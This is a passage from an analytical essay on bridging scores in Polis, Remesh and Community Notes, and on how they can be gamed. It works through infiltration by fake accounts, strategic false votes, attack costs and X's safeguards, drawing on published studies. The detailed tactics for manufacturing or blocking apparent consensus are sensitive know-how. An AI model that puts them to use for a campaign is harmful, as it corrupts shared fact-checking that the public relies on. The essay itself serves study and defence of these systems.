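Their own check of Polis supports the criticism. They reproduced the scores of 371 statements from one conversation almost exactly when they used the groups that Polis had found. They then regrouped the participants with a version of k-means built to follow the Polis method closely, and recalculated the scores. The order of the statements was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but at least one score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main difference between the two methods was that Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting from the previous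 ones, while the researchers clustered the final votes in one go. A change of that size could decide whether a statement makes the published list, or becomes a principle where organisers use Polis to help write an AI constitution.

Their most striking example is an experimental approval vote held alongside the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. Forty-seven percent approved of François Bayrou, a centrist. Polis's score ranked him eleventh and Arlette Laguiller first, even though more voters approved of him than of her, and his supporters disagreed with one another more than hers did.

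To avoid relying on one division of the voters, Blair and colleagues split them once for each statement y, into those who approve y and those who don't. A rule such as the product or the minimum then scores statement x across the two groups, and x's final score is the average over all the splits. They call this a mean split function.

Their smallest example has six voters and two statements. Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve x, and voters 1 and 5 approve y. One of the two voters who approve y also approves x, as do three of the four who don't, so x's product is 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8, and its minimum is 1/2. One of the four voters who approve x also approves y, as does one of the two who don't, so y's product is 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8, and its minimum is 1/4.

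Blair and colleagues prove that mean split functions are the only scores that meet three conditions:

- The names of the voters make no difference.
- Copying every voter the same number of times makes no difference.
- If two sets of statements are combined, a statement's score is the average of its scores on the two sets, weighted by the number of statements in each.

The result depends mostly on the third condition, which is open to dispute. It gives every statement the same weight as a line of disagreement, however trivial. Someone who submits ten versions of one statement makes the split over it count about ten times. Small and colleagues report that near-duplicates become more common as a Polis conversation grows, so this overcounting could happen without bad intent. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to remove irrelevant statements, and suggest that a later version could give less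 weight to platitudes.

### Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean

A mean split function still needs a rule for scoring each split. Blair and colleagues propose one rule that builds on Polis's approach and a family of rules that builds on Remesh's.

The first, pairwise disagreement, multiplies the product of the two approval rates by 4w(1 − w), where w is the share of voters on one side of the split. This corrects for group size. In the earlier example with 30 approvers in each group, the plain product is 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members but 0.36 if each has 50, even though the only difference is how the people who disapprove are divided between the groups. Pairwise disagreement is 0.36 in both cases.

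The score can also be interpreted without reference to groups. It is proportional to a sum over every pair of people who approve x, where each pair adds the share of all statements on which the two voted differently. A statement therefore scores higher when more people approve it or when its approvers disagree more on other statements. Doubling the number of approvers, while keeping the average disagreement between them the same, quadruples the score.

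The second proposal, the p-mean, is a family of averages of the two approval rates:

(w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the approval rates on the two sides. With p set to 1, the formula gives the share of all voters who approve. As p falls, the lower of the two rates matters more, and at minus infinity the formula gives Remesh's minimum. In the first worked example, 65 of A's 70 members and none of B's 30 approve of statement P. Across that division, P scores 0.65 with p at 1, about 0.46 with p at one half, and zero with any p of 0 or below. Some values of p therefore give a fairly high score to a statement that only one side likes.

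The rules ranked different statements first in a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. Under pairwise disagreement, the top statement called the policy a good if imperfect start on income inequality (72% approval). Under the minimum version of the p-mean, it was a statement that no business should pay less than a living wage (63%), and under Polis's product, it was a warning that customers would have to pay more (59%). Blair and colleagues think the p-mean's top statement looks the most bridging, but this is partly a matter of judgement because they base it on how the statement's approvers are spread over a map of the voters.

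### How well the scores survive missing votes

The new measures estimate each approval rate from the people who voted on both statements, so they don't need to fill in missing votes. To test this, Blair and colleagues took complete votes from experiments at the French elections of 2002 and 2007, hid some of them, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full data. They did this twenty times at each of several levels, with between 5% and 95% of the votes visible.

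When they hid votes at random, the rankings from both new measures stayed close to the originals, but Polis's ranking got noticeably worse once fewer than half of the votes were visible. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, its ranking was negatively correlated with the true one at low levels of visible votes, meaning that it tended to reverse the order. This looks serious, because in a public collection of Polis conversations the median share of votes present is only 15.5%.

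The test is probably too harsh on Polis. The elections had only 16 and 12 candidates, and the researchers kept Polis's rule of counting only voters with at least seven votes. If they applied this rule after hiding the votes, as their description implies, then with a random 15% visible, only about 15 of the 2,597 voters would have qualified in 2002 and about two of the 2,836 in 2007, too few for any clustering method to do much with. In the Seattle conversation, which had 54 statements, a similar share of visible votes comes to more than eight per person. The comparison shows that the new measures use sparse votes more efficiently, but it doesn't show that typical Polis rankings are reversed. The changes caused by re-clustering and Bayrou's eleventh place are better evidence against the single division, because they don't depend on hidden votes.

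Blair and colleagues also prove that their estimates become accurate with enough participants, and that the number required grows only slowly with the number of statements. But the guarantee is of little practical use at present. If each of the Seattle conversation's 54 statements got votes from 15.7% of participants, their formula gives a requirement of roughly 1.6 billion people to guarantee that one statement's pairwise disagreement score is within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability. The researchers say that such worst-case figures may be out of reach for current platforms, and rely on their experiments to show that far fewer participants are enough.

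### A guarantee for every subset of voters

Averaging over many ways of dividing voters can still leave a particular minority unprotected. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stronger requirement, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Any set of voters should be able to block some statements, and larger sets should be able to block more, whether or not an algorithm has identified them as groups.

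A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the available statements to it. For a coalition with 60% of the voters, the threshold is 40%. A small minority can therefore block only the statements it likes least, while larger coalitions can also block statements they find mediocre. The statements that no coalition can block make up the proportional veto core.

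With 100 voters and 101 statements, a simple way to find a statement in the core is for each voter in turn to strike out the remaining statement they like least. The last statement left is always in the core. Chooi and colleagues extend the idea to an unlimited supply of statements, such as those a language model can write. They require a coalition's preferred set to exceed the usual requirement by a small margin of error, ε. Their method samples statements and voters, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², regardless of population size.

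The Habermas machine is an AI system that drafts statements for a group from its members' opinions and uses a voting method called the Schulze rule to choose among them. Suppose it produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule picks the insult. Under the proportional veto core, the minority can block the insult because its members prefer the other 99% of the statements.

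In tests with preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, the Schulze rule and plurality voting sometimes picked statements far outside the core. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually did well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population. Real voters' preferences might be less orderly than these simulated ones.

The guarantee also depends on which statements are in the pool. If an organised majority floods the pool with variants of its own proposal, a 30% minority may no longer prefer 70% of the statements to any of those variants, and so may lose its veto. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to voters, and suggest using a suitably neutral language model. That may help where a model writes the statements, but on Polis the participants write them.

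### Infiltrating the other group

Extra accounts that openly vote with group A cannot raise the product of a statement that has no support in B, but they can be much more effective by posing as members of B.

In the first worked example, 65 of A's 70 members and none of B's 30 approve P, while 35 of A's members and 21 of B's approve Q. In this illustration, an organiser who supports P creates accounts that vote as B does on everything else, so the clustering puts them in B. The accounts then approve P and reject Q. The figures leave out pseudo-counts, which would change them only slightly.

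| Accounts posing as B | P: product | Q: product | P: minimum | Q: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

If 20 infiltrators join B and its real members don't change their views, P's approval in B rises from 0 in 30 to 20 in 50, and its product rises from 0 to 0.37. Q's approval in B falls from 21 in 30 to 21 in 50, which reduces its product from 0.35 to 0.21. Twelve infiltrators are enough to put P's product ahead of Q's. Under the minimum rule it takes 22, because P's near-unanimous support in A doesn't raise its score.

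Disguising accounts as members of B takes some work on Polis, where each account must cast at least seven votes to count and vote like B on enough statements to be grouped with it. The disguise could also fail if the accounts vote too much alike, because k-means may then place them in a third group. In that case, P's score would stay close to zero because the real members of B still reject P, but Q's score would also collapse because the new group unanimously rejects Q.

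Fixed groups remove the need for a voting history but make infiltration easier. If a platform accepts whatever people say about themselves, an infiltrator only has to lie about which group she belongs to. Remesh's minimum is therefore only as secure as the process for recruiting participants. It is much safer in a dialogue among invited members of a known network than in one anyone can join through a public link.

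Pairwise disagreement can be calculated without defining groups, but fake supporters of P still raise it more if they otherwise vote like B. Suppose that members of A differ from one another on 20% of statements and from members of B on 80%. An extra account that approves P and otherwise votes like A adds 65 × 0.2, or 13, to the sum of disagreements between P's supporters. One that otherwise votes like B adds 65 × 0.8, or 52, which is four times as much.

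This weakness follows from the aim of bridging and would be hard to remove by adjusting a formula. A score that rewards agreement between people who differ elsewhere also rewards people for seeming to differ elsewhere. The scores are calculated only from votes, so they cannot distinguish someone from another group who has come to agree from someone pretending to belong to that group. Community Notes is open to the same tactic, and researchers have measured what it takes to carry it out there.

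The proportional veto core gives no such bonus, because it counts every account equally, whatever side it appears to be on. Fake accounts still dilute everyone else's power. With 20 of them, B's 30 real members make up 25% of the voters instead of 30%, so to block P they must agree that more than 75% of the statements are better than P.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* concedes that there are several ways to game the tool, but claims that many would be trivial to detect in the data. It gives no details, to avoid speeding up an arms race. The claim is plausible for a crowd of accounts with identical votes, but less convincing for careful infiltrators, who may look just like real members of B with an unusual opinion about P. The page also argues that a large turnout from one camp is valuable and isn't gaming. This is reasonable if the voters are sincere and open, although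 they can still suppress a rival statement.

### Misreporting on one statement to help another

A real participant with a single account can exploit the same weakness. The six-voter example from Blair and colleagues can illustrate this, though the calculation here is not theirs. Voter 2 approves x but not y. Suppose she falsely approves y as well. Three people now appear to approve y, and two of them approve x. Two of the three who don't approve y approve x, so x has the same approval rate on both sides of the split over y.

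| Rule | x: honest votes | x: after the lie | y: honest votes | y: after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 3/8 | 4/9 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Minimum | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

The score of x has risen under all three rules, even though nobody has changed their vote on x. It rose because voter 2 now appears to support x from the other side of the argument about y. The score of y also rises, and under the product it rises more than the score of x, so the lie would be a poor way to beat y. The lie makes sense if x has to pass a fixed threshold, such as 0.4, or if x is mainly competing with a third statement.

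The second case arises if we add a statement z that voters 3, 4, 5 and 6 approve, and score each statement by its average product over all three splits, counting its product on its own split as zero. With honest votes, x and z tie at 0.29. If voter 2 falsely approves y, x rises to 0.31 and z drops to 0.28, while y rises from 0.08 to 0.17 but remains last. Voter 2 likes x and doesn't like z, so her false vote for y gets her the result she prefers.

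One vote has this much effect only because there are six voters. In a conversation with hundreds of participants, a single lie would rarely matter, and the liar would need a fair idea of how others had voted. Polis organisers can reveal some of this information by showing participants the groups and the leading statements while voting is open. Real participants could then agree to approve a harmless statement from the other side, with little harm to their own aims.

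Blair and colleagues do not analyse how voters might exploit their measures. They mention strategic voting once, in their discussion, as one of several possible sources of disagreement that the measures treat alike. None of their conditions for a good bridging score requires that voting honestly be in a voter's interest.

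## How coordinated raters can manufacture agreement, and the defences

People who pose as the other side can defeat the scores of Polis and Remesh, and in principle they can also defeat Community Notes. An organiser needs accounts that seem to disagree with one another and then all rate the same note "helpful". This manufactures agreement, because the note appears to have cross-group support when the accounts only pretend to hold opposing views.

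### A baseline from before bridging

In *HawkEye* (2021), Mujumdar and Kumar tested how easily fake accounts could manipulate Birdwatch, which still used its original rule at the time. Using all the notes and ratings from the pilot's first eleven weeks, they found that a few fake accounts could lift any randomly chosen note into the top ranks.

Birdwatch displayed the notes with the highest shares of "helpful" ratings most prominently, so an unrated note needed only five fake "helpful" ratings to rank among the top notes. A note with three "helpful" ratings out of five needed eight more to pass the 84% rule. Attackers had few honest ratings to outweigh, because the 17,682 ratings covered only 3,445 of the 6,271 notes, an average of about five per rated note.

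Mujumdar and Kumar proposed a replacement that estimates each rater's trustworthiness from how close her ratings come to the credibility of the notes. That credibility depends on the trustworthiness of the raters. Community Notes' rater filter is similarly circular.

The 2021 findings don't apply to the present system, because a bridging rule discounts support from a single camp. Selvam and colleagues also say they don't apply, although they describe the old rule as a simple majority threshold when it was much stricter. For the bridging rule, the question is how many accounts it takes to manufacture agreement when they don't all appear to come from one camp.

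### Positions that raters build for themselves

Contributors choose which notes to rate and how to rate them, so someone who controls several accounts can give each one a rating history that the model will place on one side or the other. This weakness follows from the decision to infer positions from ratings, so X can't remove it by fixing a bug or preventing break-ins.

To see how much an account's apparent position matters, suppose 40 raters at −0.5 and 40 at +0.5 have rated a note, and 36 of the first group but only 12 of the second found it helpful. With a global average of 0.17, no rater leniency and the usual penalties, the note's intercept is about 0.38 and its position about −0.54. The note narrowly fails both parts of the basic display rule, because its intercept is below 0.40 and its position is outside ±0.5.

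| "Helpful" ratings added | Note intercept | Note position | Passes the basic rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.54 | No |
| 5 from accounts at −0.4 | 0.39 | −0.56 | No |
| 25 from accounts at −0.4 | 0.42 | −0.62 | No |
| 5 from accounts at +0.4 | 0.41 | −0.49 | Yes |

Twenty-five extra supporters from the note's own side raise its intercept above the threshold but move its position further from the centre, so it stays hidden. Five who appear to come from the other side are enough to display it. The model cannot distinguish raters from the other side who were persuaded by the note from raters who are only posing as the other side.

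### What Selvam and colleagues tested

*Gaming Consensus*, which Selvam and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, measures how vulnerable real notes are to this. Three of its seven authors are at Stanford University. The other four work on Community Notes for X's parent company, xAI, and the lead author previously interned on that team. The company's staff therefore had an interest in the results. The finding of a weakness is more credible because it counts against their own product, but their claims about how well their safeguards work call for more caution.

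The researchers used the public record of notes and ratings from January 2021 to January 2025 and ran every test in simulation. They first tested whether fake accounts could obtain a chosen position. They gave each of 100 simulated accounts a target between −0.5 and 0.5 and had it rate 100 existing notes. When they refitted the model with these ratings included, the accounts' positions ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real raters but not its extremes.

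The second test used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. For each note below the threshold, the researchers estimated the smallest number of extra ratings that would raise its intercept above 0.40, which they call the manipulation resistance score. Their method adds the single most effective rating, refits the note and repeats. They calculated the score twice, once with accounts limited to the positions reached in the simulation and once with accounts allowed the wider range found among real raters.

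| Notes with an intercept below | Movable with fewer than 10 ratings, positions −0.4 to 0.4 | Movable with fewer than 10 ratings, positions −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (clearly unhelpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The abstract reports 10.7%, which is the figure for the lower half of notes at the wider range of positions. For the range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%. The 7.0% figure is better supported, but the simulation included no targets beyond ±0.5, so it doesn't rule out more extreme positions.

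The rows overlap, and most of the exposed notes lie just under the threshold. Together, the last two rows imply that roughly half or more of the notes with intercepts between 0.24 and 0.40 could each have been moved over the threshold by fewer than ten ratings. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be moved over it with so few. Notes with more ratings were generally harder to move, but some with many ratings were still exposed.

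Selvam and colleagues call the notes in the lower half "lower quality", but they are lower quality only by the model's measure, the intercept. An accurate note that one side refuses to accept can have the same intercept as a misleading one, and the study didn't check which notes were accurate. Its percentages measure how often coordinated raters could override the bridging rule, not how much false information would result.

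This is a considerable improvement on the 2021 baseline, when a few accounts could promote any note. Now they can promote only some notes, and they must first build up a rating history. Some of the improvement, however, comes from growth in the number of ratings. The average note in the 2025 data had about 69, so a handful of fake ones would have counted for less under almost any rule.

Some of the study's simplifications make an attack look easier than it is. It assumes that nobody else rates the note in response, but a note that becomes visible attracts new raters, who may vote it down again. Their votes might come too late if the organiser wants the note on display only for the few hours when a post is circulating. Other simplifications make the attack look harder. The study added ratings one at a time, but a search for the best combination could find a smaller set that works. It also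 gave every fake account average leniency, but approval from a rater with a harsh record raises a note's intercept more.

The fake accounts in the second test also held exactly the positions the researchers wanted. When the researchers shifted each position at random by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one extra rating in 99% of cases, so an organiser would not need precise control of the accounts' positions.

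### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a score

If the raters' positions are held fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rating is a point, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's position. The note intercept is the line's height at zero minus the global average and the raters' average leniency.

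Suppose two raters, at −0.4 and −0.6, both rate a note helpful. Without penalties, the line through these points is flat and its height at zero is 1. If a third rater, at −1, then rates the note not helpful, the best-fitting line drops at the far left but stays near 1 at −0.4 and −0.6. It therefore slopes steeply upwards, and its height at zero rises to about 1.86, although no real rating can be higher than 1. This happens only because nobody near the centre has rated the note, so the model is extrapolating from one side.

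Penalties make the effect much smaller. In X's production code, their total weight on a note depends on the average number of ratings per note across the platform, so they matter most for notes with few ratings. For example, on the same assumptions as before, a note with 70 "helpful" ratings, half from raters at −0.4 and half from raters at −0.6, has an intercept just under 0.40. One "not helpful" rating from a rater at −1 raises it to 0.44, while a "helpful" rating from the same rater would raise it only to 0.41.

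Selvam and colleagues derive the condition for this. Let m be the average position of the existing raters, s² the variance of their positions and x the position of the new rater. For a note with about the average number of ratings, a "not helpful" rating does more for the score than a "helpful" one when

s² < m(x − m) − 0.03.

The existing raters must therefore be close together on one side, with the new rater further out in the same direction. In the example, s² is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.22. If the existing raters' average position is zero, the right-hand side is negative and the condition can't hold, so a note with balanced raters is safe. The condition is also hard to meet with the accounts in the simulation. For an account at 0.4, the right-hand side is at most 0.01, so the existing raters' positions must have a standard deviation below 0.1.

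The result matters more for the theory of manipulation than for its practice. Unlike a majority vote on whether to display one note, the fitted line is not strategyproof, even when all the raters' positions are fixed and no other note is at stake. The rater at −1 who honestly rates the note as bad raises its score, so she would have done better not to rate it. Someone with the same position who wants the note to appear gains most by pretending to dislike it. In this example, either the limit on note position or X's requirement for support from both sides would still keep the note hidden.

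### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of moving one note by adding the costs of training a model to forecast how notes will score, maintaining the accounts, and casting the votes.

cost = model + (votes × accounts per vote × cost of an account) + (votes × cost of a vote)

They estimate that the model costs roughly nothing. Each account needs a phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each vote takes ten seconds of a person's time, worth five cents at California's minimum wage. Ten votes from ten separate accounts therefore cost 0 + 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05, or $30.50, almost all of it for the accounts.

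This estimate leaves out much of the preparation. Each simulated account had already made about a hundred ratings, which adds $50 for ten accounts at the same five cents a rating. If the organiser has to pay for the phone numbers throughout the six months before an account can rate, that adds another $150, for a total of about $230. Ready-made accounts might cost more or less than that.

The formula leaves out the risk that X detects the accounts and ignores them. It also assigns the full cost of the accounts to one note, although an organiser could reuse them. Reuse lowers the cost per note but makes detection more likely, so the cost of a long campaign depends largely on how well detection works, which the model doesn't estimate. Even $230 would be trivial for a political campaign or a government. The estimate is more useful for comparing defences, because it indicates that making votes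 more expensive would achieve little, while requiring more accounts for each vote would achieve a lot.

### The safeguards around the model

The percentages and the $30.50 describe the core model alone. X surrounds it with further checks, four of which bear directly on manufactured agreement.

**Correlated-rater detection.** X looks for accounts whose ratings coincide more often than chance would explain. It can drop their ratings, or refit the model without them and see whether a note's intercept changes a lot. Of the four checks, this one is best suited to the attack, because accounts that repeatedly support the same notes leave a visible pattern. It is much weaker against accounts that cooperate only once. Like-minded volunteers who follow the same news may also rate the same notes alike, so a sensitive detector would discard some honest ratings.

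X extended this check in May 2025 to cover coordination between the people who write notes and those who rate them. According to the announcement quoted in BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), ratings with anomalous correlations no longer help a note to reach "helpful" status. Social Media Today took this to mean that X counts coordinated ratings as one user's, but that detail isn't in the quoted text. The quoted text also covers only ratings that help a note to appear, so it is unclear how X treats coordinated votes against one.

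**Exclusion of the most active raters.** X recalculates each note's intercept without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result falls below a set level, the note must collect more ratings. This limits what an organiser can do by using a few accounts repeatedly. It does nothing about accounts with a hundred ratings each, which look ordinary. By March 2025, the platform had collected about 110 ratings for every person who had signed up. The rule also delays notes that depend on the most active raters, who are often the most committed volunteers.

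**Minimum support from both sides.** A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero, and sometimes the minimum is higher. This stops a moderate group on one side from publishing a note by itself. It does little to prevent manufactured agreement, because the organiser already has accounts on both sides. Selvam and colleagues expect it to add only a few votes to the number the organiser needs. It also means an honest note has to wait until at least four people on its less sympathetic side have seen it and rated it helpful.

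**Scores from solicited ratings.** X added this check, which it calls population sample filtering, because of the study. Contributors rate some notes because they come across them, and others because X asks them to, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. X now calculates a second score from the solicited ratings alone. If the two scores differ by more than a set margin, the note can't become "helpful".

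An organiser of fake accounts can choose which notes they rate but not which notes X asks them to rate. If X invited a random 1% of accounts to rate each note, an organiser with ten accounts would receive an average of 0.1 invitations per note. She would need 1,000 accounts to expect ten invitations, which would raise the estimated cost of one note from $30.50 to about $3,000. The 1% is an illustration, as Selvam and colleagues don't give the share that X uses.

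The hundredfold increase also assumes that the organiser still needs ten votes, but fewer might be enough because the solicited set contains fewer honest ratings than the full one. Sampling also protects any particular note better than the system as a whole. If an organiser doesn't mind which of many notes she promotes, several of her accounts will sometimes be invited to rate the same one by chance.

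Selvam and colleagues present this check as one that doesn't slow the evaluation of notes, but random variation in the ratings probably limits its accuracy. If a note has 20 solicited ratings and 60% are "helpful", that share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A strict margin would therefore block some notes that nobody had manipulated, while a loose one would let more manipulation through. Collecting more solicited ratings would reduce the problem but take time.

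X already uses delay as another defence, making notes wait before they appear. In March 2025, Community Notes lengthened these waits and let the model that predicts unstable notes impose the longer one more often. The model could then delay up to 60% of the notes that would eventually keep their "helpful" status, up from 25%. More than half of the good notes may therefore wait longer so that X can catch the unstable ones.

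A safeguard against one kind of manipulation can make another easier. Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, such as unreliable sources, and X raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 for a note that attracts many negative reasons. This makes a bad note harder to promote, but people who want to block a good one may need fewer votes if they choose their reasons carefully.

### Defences that X could tighten further

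Selvam and colleagues find a drawback to raising each of the other parts of the cost formula. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive but exclude some honest contributors. Requiring real names would remove the anonymity that protects contributors from retaliation. Puzzles designed to stop automated voting would slow everyone down while leaving votes cheap. A higher threshold would hide more good notes along with the bad ones.

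X could also place raters on more than one dimension, so that fake accounts would have to imitate more than one kind of disagreement. But the added dimensions might capture differences in tone, writing style or humour. A note would then score higher for pleasing both people who enjoy jokes and people who don't, which has little to do with bridging a social divide.

The most obvious remaining defence would be to stop publishing the ratings. X already delays their release by 48 hours, so an organiser has to forecast the scores of new notes, but Selvam and colleagues could do this reasonably well from a note's text alone. They trained their model on notes written up to September 2024 and tested it on notes from November 2024 to January 2025, so its accuracy doesn't depend on having the results in advance.

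Making the data private would make this harder, though perhaps not by much. In the United States the line of disagreement roughly follows left and right, and a person with no data can guess how a typical supporter of either party would rate a note about a politician. Secrecy would mainly make an organiser less precise in positioning raters, and the attack tolerates such errors fairly well. It would do more harm to outside scrutiny, because nobody outside X could have measured the weakness without public ratings.

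Openness also makes coordinated raters harder to detect. According to the announcement in BetaNews, X's detector of coordinated raters uses only public data and has only public effects. Platforms usually also use private signals, such as shared devices or internet addresses, to find fake accounts. X can still use these signals to suspend accounts for breaking its rules, but a scoring system that anyone must be able to reproduce can't rely on them. Organisers can also read the published detection code and learn what it detects.

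### Modelled and measured protection

The hundredfold increase in effort is a calculation from the formula. Selvam and colleagues describe how each safeguard should affect an attack but don't repeat the simulation with the safeguards switched on. They also don't report how many manipulated notes the new check has stopped or how many honest ones it has blocked. There is still good reason to expect the check on solicited ratings to help, because it targets the attack's main strength, the freedom to choose which notes to rate.

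Evidence from outside X is mainly about votes against notes. Truong and colleagues simulated coordinated raters who suppress notes of one leaning, and Indicator's *Inside a pro-conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five real accounts that did something similar. Neither tests whether the safeguards stop accounts that appear to be on opposite sides from coordinating to promote a note.

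X released the new safeguard as part of its open-source algorithm, so outsiders can study how it works. Repeating the full attack would be harder, because X's developer terms forbid outsiders to train models on the text of notes, as Selvam and colleagues did to forecast the scores. The ban is more likely to deter a university team than someone who already plans to break X's rules with fake accounts.

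It is also unclear how far the figures apply to other platforms. Selvam and colleagues say that Meta's notes system also uses matrix factorisation, so it probably has the same basic weakness. But Meta's score combines consensus with helpfulness, which Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) defines as the number of "helpful" ratings from contributors who have rated enough notes. Fake accounts that appear to be on opposite sides could raise both parts of the score. The number needed depends on how Meta weights the two parts and which fake accounts its checks catch.

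## How raters can block notes, and what has happened on live platforms

A note needs support from both sides of the line of disagreement to be displayed, so one side can block it by refusing support. People who want a note gone can therefore vote openly with their own side, without posing as the other camp. Under the scoring rule, their refusal counts as a sign that the note doesn't bridge the disagreement.

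### Why blocking is easier than promoting

Suppose again that two camps of raters sit at −0.5 and +0.5, with the penalties left out. If everyone in the first camp rates a note helpful, the note still needs "helpful" ratings from more than half of the raters in the second. Otherwise the gap between the two camps' ratings puts the note's position outside the limit, and extra supporters in the first camp can't bring it back. If ten raters in the second camp have all rated the note helpful, ten "not helpful" ratings from the same camp are enough to hide it.

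With penalties, the number depends on how far the note is above the threshold. Suppose 40 raters at −0.5 and 40 at +0.5 have rated a note, and 36 of the first group and 20 of the second found it helpful. Under the assumptions of the earlier promotion example, the note has an intercept of 0.47 and is displayed.

| "Not helpful" ratings added | Note intercept | Note position | Passes the basic rule? |
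|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | −0.36 | Yes |
| 5 from accounts at +0.4 | 0.44 | −0.40 | Yes |
| 17 from accounts at +0.4 | 0.398 | −0.48 | No |
| 10 from accounts at −0.4 | 0.396 | −0.24 | No |

In this example, 17 open opponents can take down a displayed note, whereas 25 open supporters from the note's own side couldn't get it displayed in the earlier one. Only ten accounts are needed if they appear to be on the note's own side. The model predicts that opponents will reject the note and partly discounts their rejections, but it doesn't predict rejections from the note's natural supporters.

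Blocking notes also does little harm to a rater's record. The rater filter does not count votes on notes that stay at "needs more ratings", which is where successful blocking often leaves them. It also does not count votes cast after a note is on display. X's May 2025 announcement on coordinated raters, as quoted by Social Media Today, does not mention votes against notes.

### A simulation in which the truth is known

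Nobody knows how helpful each note on the real platform truly is, so nobody can count the good notes that raters have wrongly blocked. In November 2025, Truong and colleagues addressed this by simulating notes and raters. They assigned each note a helpfulness and a position, and each rater a leniency and a position. They then generated ratings from these values, ran X's public code on the ratings, and compared its decisions with each note's assigned helpfulness.

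Their main datasets each had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings (roughly 92 per note). The researchers copied the uneven distribution of ratings from X's data, where a few notes and a few raters account for a large share. They also chose settings that reproduced the real mix of answers: 59.6% "helpful", 37.4% "not helpful" and 3.0% "somewhat helpful".

A simulated rater's answer depends on the sum of the same four terms as in X's formula, calculated from their true values. At a total of 0.6, the rater marks the note helpful about 95% of the time, and at 0.4, not helpful about 95% of the time. At 0.5, the three answers are equally likely.

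A note counts as truly helpful if its true values would pass X's basic display rule. Truong and colleagues report mainly two kinds of error:

- The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that stay hidden.
- The pollution rate is the share of displayed notes that are not truly helpful.

If 100 notes are truly helpful and the algorithm displays 80 notes, 60 of which are truly helpful, the suppression rate is 40% and the pollution rate is 25%.

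### Errors with honest raters

When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm did very well, with a suppression rate of 1.3% and a pollution rate of 7.0%. It did much worse on the realistic datasets, where each rater saw only a tiny share of the notes.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how much worse. The results section reports a suppression rate above 40% in every condition, but the discussion gives 30–40% for both rates in the baseline, where raters are honest and unpolarised. The paper also gives two values, 0.25 and 0.5, for how widely positions vary in that baseline.

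Its other figures fit the higher suppression rate better. The algorithm displayed about 20% of the simulated notes. If 30–40% of those were not truly helpful, 12–14% of all notes were both displayed and truly helpful. At least 26% of all notes were truly helpful under either setting, so at least about 46% of the truly helpful notes must have stayed hidden.

Some kinds of honest behaviour made the errors larger. Suppression rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency, and pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were strongly polarised. Both rates rose when raters mainly chose notes from their own side and fell when they mainly chose notes from the other side, which makes sense for a rule that relies on ratings from across the divide.

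The pollution rate overstates how badly the honest baseline performs, because it counts a note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 as a full error. At the baseline settings, a rater of average leniency would rate a politically neutral note helpful more than 99% of the time whether its true helpfulness was 0.35 or 0.45, so only harsher raters could reveal the difference. Many of the errors are therefore probably near misses, and the displayed notes were on average only about 1.2% less helpful than the notes that should have been displayed.

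### Adding raters who suppress good notes

Truong and colleagues then had some raters act in bad faith. An indiscriminate bad rater rates poor notes honestly but reverses her ratings of truly helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every truly helpful note stayed hidden and every displayed note was unhelpful. When bad raters did it only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to have the same effect. They didn't need to coordinate, since each voted against notes she thought were good.

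Coordinated bad raters reversed their answers only on truly helpful notes from one side of the line, as a party's supporters might do to protect their own politicians. The effect became visible when they made up about 5% of raters. When they made up about 20% of raters, all the truly helpful notes on the targeted side stayed hidden, and the share of that side's notes that were displayed fell from about 20% to 1%. Notes on the other side appeared slightly more often.

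These errors were larger than the earlier near misses. When 25% of raters were coordinated saboteurs, the targeted notes that still appeared were on average 55% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. Notes on the other side were about 8% less helpful.

Saboteurs had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to hide 90% of the targeted side's helpful notes, depending on how the other raters behaved. Sabotage was hardest when raters were unpolarised and chose which notes to rate without regard to side. It was easier when raters were polarised, and also when they generally preferred to rate their own side's notes or the other side's. Rating mostly the other side's notes therefore reduces the errors that honest raters cause but makes sabotage easier.

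### Why the rater filter fails

The rater filter should catch people who keep rejecting good notes. In the simulations, it removed nearly all the bad raters when there were few of them, but it stopped working when indiscriminate bad raters made up about 12% of raters.

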